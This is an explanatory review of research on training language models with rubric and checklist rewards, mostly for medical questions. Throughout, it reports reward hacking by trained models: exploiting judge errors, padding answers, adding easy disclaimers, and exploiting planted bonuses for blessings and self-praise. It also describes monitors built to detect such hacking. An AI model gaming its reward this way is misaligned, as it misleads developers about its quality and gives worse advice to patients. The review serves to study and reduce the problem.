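One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The table shows shortened criteria with the weights the researchers used in training, and applies them to two invented answers. The first calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it, with a warning about overcorrection. The second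 recommends 150 mEq and briefly explains why.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
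| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.49** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward, although the judge made no mistake, because four easier items outweigh the recommendation that matters most. This effect is called compensation. If the judge also credits the fourth criterion because the steps are there, the dangerous answer's reward rises to 0.68.

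Rubrics are only partly transparent, because anyone can read the seven criteria above and see which ones an answer met, but not why the judge counted them as met. The full collection is also far from simple. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, for a total of about 155,000 criteria. Constitutional AI, an earlier method discussed in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), applied one set of written principles to every question.

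### Evidence that rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who also wrote the rubrics for grading the answers. In one experiment, Gunjal's team trained a small model with different rewards on 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

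| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

For the rubric runs in this table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked better than the weighted sum in the main experiments, though Gunjal and colleagues note that a sum is easier to interpret.

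The weights mattered little, as Dawes would have expected. In a related test, removing the labels marking each criterion's importance raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which list mistakes to avoid, left the score at 37.2 percent. The researchers suspect that language models write weak pitfall criteria, because writing a good one requires anticipating what the policy will get wrong.

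One weakness of the main results is that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, both assigned the rewards in training and graded the final test, HealthBench. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would have scored well on HealthBench too. On multiple-choice science questions, which are less open to this objection, the rubric-trained model did up to 7 percent better, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings.

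Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, studied general instructions rather than medical ones. To write a checklist, they had language models produce answers of varying quality to an instruction and then list the ways those answers could fail. A judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and small programs helped check exact requirements such as a word count. The table compares a model trained with these scores to models trained with two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

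| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, but Skywork did better on the last two, which test general conversation, so the paper's title overstates the result. Skywork was also more accurate on a standard test of picking the better of two answers, scoring 98 percent on reasoning questions compared with 88.5 percent for the checklists. However, it was the worse reward for teaching a model to follow detailed instructions.

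The optimization pressure in this study was low. The starting model wrote two answers to each instruction, and training used a fixed set of these pairs, so the policy could not keep searching for weaknesses in the checklist. Even so, in early experiments some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one maximum-weight requirement to every checklist: the answer should address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone.

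### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) applied much more pressure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. (Reward hacking is the usual term for when a policy games its reward during training.) Three of the researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. A medical run made five passes through the data with 16 answers per question, which came to about a million graded answers, 25 times as many as in the BLEU experiment.

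Each training run used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

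| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medical | from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |
| Best HealthBench score (21.4% before training) | 29.3% | 31.9% |
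| HealthBench score at the last test | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By the end of training, about two thirds of the new medical credit the policy earned from the weak judge was false. A judge that wrongly credits a tenth of all criteria can be wrong about most of the newly credited ones, because each training step favors whatever earns credit, including the judge's mistakes.

The share of false credits would also rise if their number stayed the same while real improvements became rarer, so the rising share alone doesn't prove that false credits became more common. The panel's score is better evidence that the policy stopped improving. On medical questions with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 25 to 38 percent by step 250 and then slipped to 36, while the judge's score kept rising. After step 200, the policy similarly lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. (The paper gives a quarter,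 but its figures imply 19 percent.) The policy still ended well above where it started, so training with even the weak judge was useful.

The two judges looked much more alike before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored 76 out of 100 and the strong one 80, about the same as the panel models. The verdicts were on older models' answers to other questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer could hardly have predicted from these two scores how differently the judges would hold up in training.

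The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find out why the judges had given false credit in some 53,000 cases. The errors fall into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the bicarbonate rubric:

- **Partial credit (36 percent).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. It might credit the calculation of 780 mEq although the answer never notes the lower dose.
- **Reading between the lines (35 percent).** The judge credits something that the answer only implies. A warning about overcorrection might earn the points for explaining that the first dose should be partial.
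- **Loose matching (29 percent).** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the exact one. Any advice about bicarbonate doses might pass for the recommendation of 150 mEq.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Better-written criteria may also help. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that supervision by doctors reduced reward hacking caused by vague criteria.

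Model size made little difference to this result. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false new credits again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On the hardest HealthBench questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and then fell to about 28. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped by more than 20 points from its peak. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, which explains why developers still train with weak ones.

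### A stopping signal from the policy itself

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop. Their method compares the policy with itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the policy would have been to write those same answers without seeing the rubric:

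gap = average of [ln p(answer, given the question) − ln p(answer, given the question and the rubric)],

where each logarithm is an average over the words and word fragments in the answer. If the policy gives them a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. A gap closer to zero means that the policy already writes as if it could see the rubric.

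This comparison is a useful measure because the panel consistently rated answers written with the rubric in view as good. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 75 percent with the rubric and 25 percent without it. A large gap is unsurprising because many criteria state the fact they ask for. The score with the rubric stayed stable during training with the weak judge, so a shrinking gap meant that answers written without the rubric had improved.

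Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it never indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the judge's score peaked.

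### When the rubric is incomplete

With the strong judge, the policy's gains were mostly real by the rubric's standard. To test whether the answers had also improved overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical questions, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse.

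| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In the other three runs, judges without the rubric also preferred the untrained model. A strong judge roughly halved the damage on medical questions and reduced it by more on science questions, but did not prevent it. The stopping signal would not have helped either, because with the strong judge the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. The policy was actually coming closer to meeting the rubrics' criteria.

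Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They sorted almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding something, such as a false statement. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the inclusion criteria, by weight, to meeting 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

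The policy improved most where points were easiest to earn. The share of safety disclaimers it supplied rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 12.5 percentage points for specific facts, which carried almost half of the total weight. Disclaimers are easy to game because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, whereas a specific fact has to be the right one for the question.

Yes-or-no grading weakens the few criteria that do penalize errors. Under a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", an answer loses the same number of points for one error as for ten. Even before training, answers met only 36 percent of such criteria, so the policy could often add more errors without losing more points. Private Medicare insurers have a similar incentive to add diagnoses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language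 Models* (2026), models in training did almost the same thing, adding rare diseases to every case to earn points.

Correctness seems to have fallen mainly because the answers got longer. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a question, its answers contained more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. The added errors matter less to a doctor who can spot them than to a patient who might act on one.

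The researchers acknowledge that these patterns are correlations, and they did not retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, come closer to a direct test. They describe the usual rubric reward as measuring *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes, but not *precision*, the share of the answer that is both correct and needed. They had a judge check each sentence of an answer for correctness and need, and rewarded a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. With equal weights, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, well below the ordinary average of 0.5, so the model no longer benefits from padding its answers.

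Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model and source of rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. When they trained the policy on recall alone, it beat its untrained version in only 10.6 percent of comparisons on medical test questions and 22.1 percent on HealthBench. When they included precision in the reward, it won 68.0 and 74.1 percent, while meeting about as many of the criteria. This is good evidence that missing penalties caused much of the damage, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the damage to adding up the criteria instead, because the same criteria did less harm after the researchers grouped them.

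### Planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's habits the policy has exploited, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a flaw of their own:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four bonuses on HealthBench and on a set of general instructions, for a total of eight runs. In six of them, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

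Hacking began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in answers to general instructions. The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already contained it. In the first 60 steps on HealthBench, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy did not exploit it until step 460. This fits with how GRPO strengthens features that accompany good answers, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

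Some of the planted flaws did serious harm. Training on the rubric alone raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below that of the untrained model. With the bonus for blessings, it ended at 43.2, so the hacking cancelled most of the gain. The bonuses were large compared with the rubric score, so the experiment shows how hacking unfolds but not how often it would happen with an ordinary judge.

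Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training records. It could read the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about what had changed, then narrowed down when the change began. The better of its two versions detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed points, missed the hacking in three runs. A blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless, so a monitor has to compare answers over time to detect that nearly all of them have come to end with one. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

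### Clinicians and model judges

The judges that rated the trained model's answers worse overall in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were language models, not clinicians. Their instructions also influenced the result. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the policy had learned to give. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent.

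The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench, where the same trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57 percent of the questions that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 percent of the weight on avoidance. But neither this model's training nor the ratings without a rubric used those rubrics, so the questions probably explain the milder reversal.

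*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what rubrics overlook by inserting a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 pairs of answers, and in 80 percent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the rubric score often stayed the same, in one case even when the dose was a hundred times too high.

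Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion named the fact in question. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, the c-statistic fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of tied scores rose from 4 to 39 percent. A policy trained on such rubrics would lose no reward for errors the rubrics miss, though Farrow and colleagues did not train one.

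The evidence on training comes from small models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. They tested the larger models only with the weak judge, so their finding about incomplete rubrics comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may make fewer false claims when they write longer answers, which would reduce the harm from rewarding completeness.

At least one stronger model improved in clinicians' judgment. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning in simulated clinics. The model scored higher on rubrics, and clinicians who did not know which model was which preferred it to the baseline, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 87.6 percent of 97 cases. It learned by treating simulated patients over whole consultations, so its success doesn't show that checklists for single answers would work as well.

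## Ways of combining and renewing checklist criteria

When a rubric reward is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing a critical item by satisfying easy ones, as the dangerous answer about bicarbonate did. Researchers have tried to prevent this by combining the criteria differently, changing them during training, and searching for loopholes before training starts. Most of these methods help somewhat, but several give up some of a checklist's advantages, which are that a person can read it and that a score means the same thing from one week to the next.

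### Compensation in prediction and in training

Compensation is useful when a score only has to predict. Any recorded feature is sometimes wrong, and in a sum, one error changes the score by no more than that feature's weight. A rule that requires every item is more fragile. Suppose that when an answer meets a criterion, a judge recognizes this 95 percent of the time, independently of the other criteria. An answer that meets all eight criteria then gets 95 percent of the points on average from a sum, but under an all-or-nothing rule it gets full credit only 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸) and no credit otherwise.

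In training, this tolerance lets a policy skip the hard criteria. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance may carry the same weight as reminding them to drink water, but it takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the damage by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, scoring about 150,000 answers in each of three runs, and then grading the model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's detailed rubric, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by clearly stating that they need emergency care.

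Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a larger 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested every 50 steps, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test, so stopping early would have helped only a little.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one against burying the referral to emergency care in a long text. Two judge models given no rubric chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs with a clear winner.

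The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. On a standard test, it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

The researchers also looked for other causes. The table gives their results for the 4B model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
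| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical items weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and ignoring those about formatting did not help either, which fits Dawes's finding that the choice of weights matters little. The strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model from learning much. The data don't seem to be the cause, because a model trained to imitate good answers from the same collection reached an appropriateness of 66.3.

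The controls for the judge are weaker. A judge from another company ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order, and a judge from the same family as the training judge also found a decline, though of only 8 points. But these judges graded only finished models, and every run used the same small judge for training. That judge's family became more lenient relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro as training went on, crediting 28 percent of the physician criteria against DeepSeek's verdict before training and about 45 percent afterwards. A stronger training judge might therefore have prevented some of the damage.

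### Testing a reward before training

A developer can find out what a reward encourages without training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic the changes that training tends to produce, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. A harmless paraphrase raised it by about 1 point, so changes of that size are probably noise.

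Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore score higher by dropping the most important advice and naming one more checklist item. Measuring these effects takes a few thousand gradings, which is very little work compared with a training run.

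It also helps to explain why other subjects were less affected. On a separate scale that allows comparison between subjects, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, and rose by 16 in creative and practical writing. In science, where the criteria require things like a derivation, naming an item did not detectably increase the reward. But all four rewards gave credit for correct material that no criterion required, so the science answers still became less focused. The researchers could not explain why writing improved.

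### Groups that count only when complete

Their repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ),

where Wⱼ is the total weight of the criteria in group j, and gⱼ is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. The next table applies this to the two bicarbonate answers, with a grouping made up for illustration.

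| Group | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose: recommends 150 mEq, explains why the first dose is partial, mentions overcorrection | 2.6 | no | yes |
| Calculation: applies the formula, uses the patient's values, shows the steps and notes the lower dose | 2.4 | no | no |
| Severity: says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | yes | no |
| **Reward as a weighted sum** | | **0.55** | **0.49** |
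| **Reward with groups** | | **0.06** | **0.49** |

The safe answer now scores much higher than the dangerous one, but the group scores are still added together. If the dangerous answer showed its steps and mentioned in passing that some doctors start with less, it would complete the calculation group and score 0.51, slightly more than the safe answer.

ProRubric therefore ends each group with a *failure clause*, a condition that reduces the group's score to zero regardless of what else the answer contains. If the calculation group's clause were "fails if the answer recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours", the dangerous answer's score would drop back to 0.06. A clause cancels only its own group, so someone has to add it to every group where it matters.

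One of the study's own rubrics shows this limit. It has 32 criteria for answers about a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The criteria fall into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails only the emergency group still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward. If an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other three criteria in a group of four, meeting the fourth completes the group only one time in eight. This discourages scattered mentions, but it can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers to one question.

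### How much grouping recovers

In the pre-training test, grouping the original criteria removed the points awarded for naming an item. With failure clauses added, the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, so the new reward was also fairly insensitive to the most harmful edit. The next table shows the training results.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
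|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall rating from the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing itself does harm. The case for the all-or-nothing rule is weaker, because partial credit worked as well, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one rating. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating worked better than a sum. These methods seem to help because no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

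The model trained with ProRubric still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute this to the groups' scores being added together, so that adding material to an answer still raises its score. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, three times the original length. The researchers also describe the gap as a tradeoff, because the untrained model's cautious answers do well on appropriateness but meet few detailed criteria. A tradeoff can't fully explain the gap, since the model trained by imitation matched ProRubric's coverage and gave far more appropriate answers. Two judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. One preferred ProRubric's answers in 67 percent of the clear cases, and the other preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent.

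The researchers achieved almost as much with a simpler change, adding one criterion to every checklist that requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. In a checklist with four groups, the new criterion would carry a fifth of the total weight. With it, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and reached 43.1 under ProRubric. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the criterion closely matches what the test measures. But the result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the damage comes from what rubrics leave out. That view is compatible with blaming the weighted sum, because a sum does the most harm when no criterion penalizes padding.

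The groups are somewhat harder to read than the checklist. The judge gives one verdict on a paragraph describing the whole group, so a developer might learn that an answer failed to recognize the emergency but not which requirement it missed. A developer would learn even less from a single overall rating. A language model writes the groups once, beforehand, so the reward stays the same throughout training. Grouping is also a poor fit for tasks that call for a complete list. On a benchmark of research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

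### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues keep the sum but change which criteria count. At each training step, they leave a random share of a question's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. The same reduced list applies to all 16 answers to the question, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies a single criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out.

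Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both leads average two points. But the first lead is either four or zero, while the second is between one and three 88 percent of the time. The signal favoring the first answer is noisier, so the policy should be slower to learn to exploit a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

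They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with a cheap judge and tested them with a stronger one. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600) and the best score each model reached at any point without dropout.

| Model and test | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
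| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have beaten dropout late in training, usually by a wide margin. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

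The medical gains may be partly luck, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with 50 percent of the criteria dropped, the score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria made the 8B medical model slightly worse than no dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what matters.

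Rubrics often ask for the same thing several times, which weakens dropout. One rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, has three criteria about the age at which it becomes rare. If dropout removes each criterion independently with a 50 percent chance, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together as a block. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of two ordinary runs of the 4B medical model. The stronger ordinary run beat both block runs.

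Dropout adds almost no computation, because the judge grades all the criteria in one call anyway. The checklist stays as written, and the question and the step number determine which criteria count toward the reward, so a developer can reconstruct any past reward. But dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Writing new criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds missing criteria to a rubric during training. At each step, the method pairs eight of the current model's answers to a question with eight from an earlier version. A second language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new criteria. After duplicates are merged, this adds about eight criteria to a human-written list of 10 to 18.

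The researchers argue that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding the right criteria therefore lowers this limit, but the argument assumes that the new criteria are part of what people want.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the method with fixed human-written rubrics. They also tried adding Viswanathan and colleagues' general requirement to answer directly and without padding.

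| Benchmark | Before | Fixed rubric | Fixed, plus general requirement | New criteria at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 34.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 38.1 |

The new criteria gave the best result in every row. However, their lead over the fixed rubric on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of that lead probably comes from longer answers. On the length-adjusted measure, a single general requirement that never changed did nearly as well.

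The new criteria also vary in quality. Some are hard to apply, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration." For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the criteria that the paper prints for one version of the method are about protecting nerve cells. This may be a mistake in the figure, but generating new criteria for every question at every training step produces far more than anyone will check.

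*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Each question has a permanent set of criteria based on an initial web search. At each step, another model reads all the current answers and adds criteria for new strengths and bad habits. For example, a new criterion can penalize the policy for copying passages word for word to make its citations look accurate. To limit the amount of judging, the system keeps only the added criteria on which the current answers differ most.

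Removing the new criteria lowered the average score by up to two points, and the gap was still growing when the comparison ended. That is small compared with the gain from this whole stage of training, which raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about ten weeks on 16 GPUs, though this covers all of the training, not just the rubrics. The method doesn't need a stronger model to write or apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen by 5.7 points with GPT models in these roles and by 4.4 with the policy's own starting model.

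Keeping only the criteria on which answers differ makes each step more informative, but it may bring old problems back. Once the policy stops copying, the criterion against copying no longer separates its answers, so the system deletes it. The policy can then copy again without penalty until the criterion returns. Refitted formulas can swing back and forth in the same way when people respond to each new version. Yang and colleagues also tested giving more weight to criteria on which answers differ. This did worse than leaving the weights alone (27.0 against 28.2 on the 8B medical test), though this too was a single run.

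Changing criteria also make progress harder to measure, because a reward of 0.6 in the first week and 0.6 in the fifth may come from different checklists. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. The developers of a clinical score like MELD can publish each version and compare it with the previous one on the same patients. A developer whose rubrics keep changing needs a fixed outside test to make a similar comparison.

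Newer systems differ in how often they change the rubric and how much they hold constant. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the model that writes the criteria together in every step, arguing that slower updates fall behind. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the criteria writer only when the rewards persistently fail to distinguish between answers, so the measure stays stable for longer. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains a single model both to answer questions and to write criteria. Because this gives the model some influence over its own grading, the system keeps a base rubric and the grader fixed.

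### Attacking the rubric first

Another option is to find and fix loopholes in the rubric before training, then leave it unchanged. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only the name would pass an answer that puts Paris in Asia. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the flaw. The system accepts the change only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new wording. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

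The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers. The original rubrics were right 70.1 percent of the time, the repaired ones 77.1 percent, and the best competing method 74.0 percent. Accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out a full flawed answer. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

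The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 to 30.2 with the original rubrics and to 33.6 with the repaired ones.

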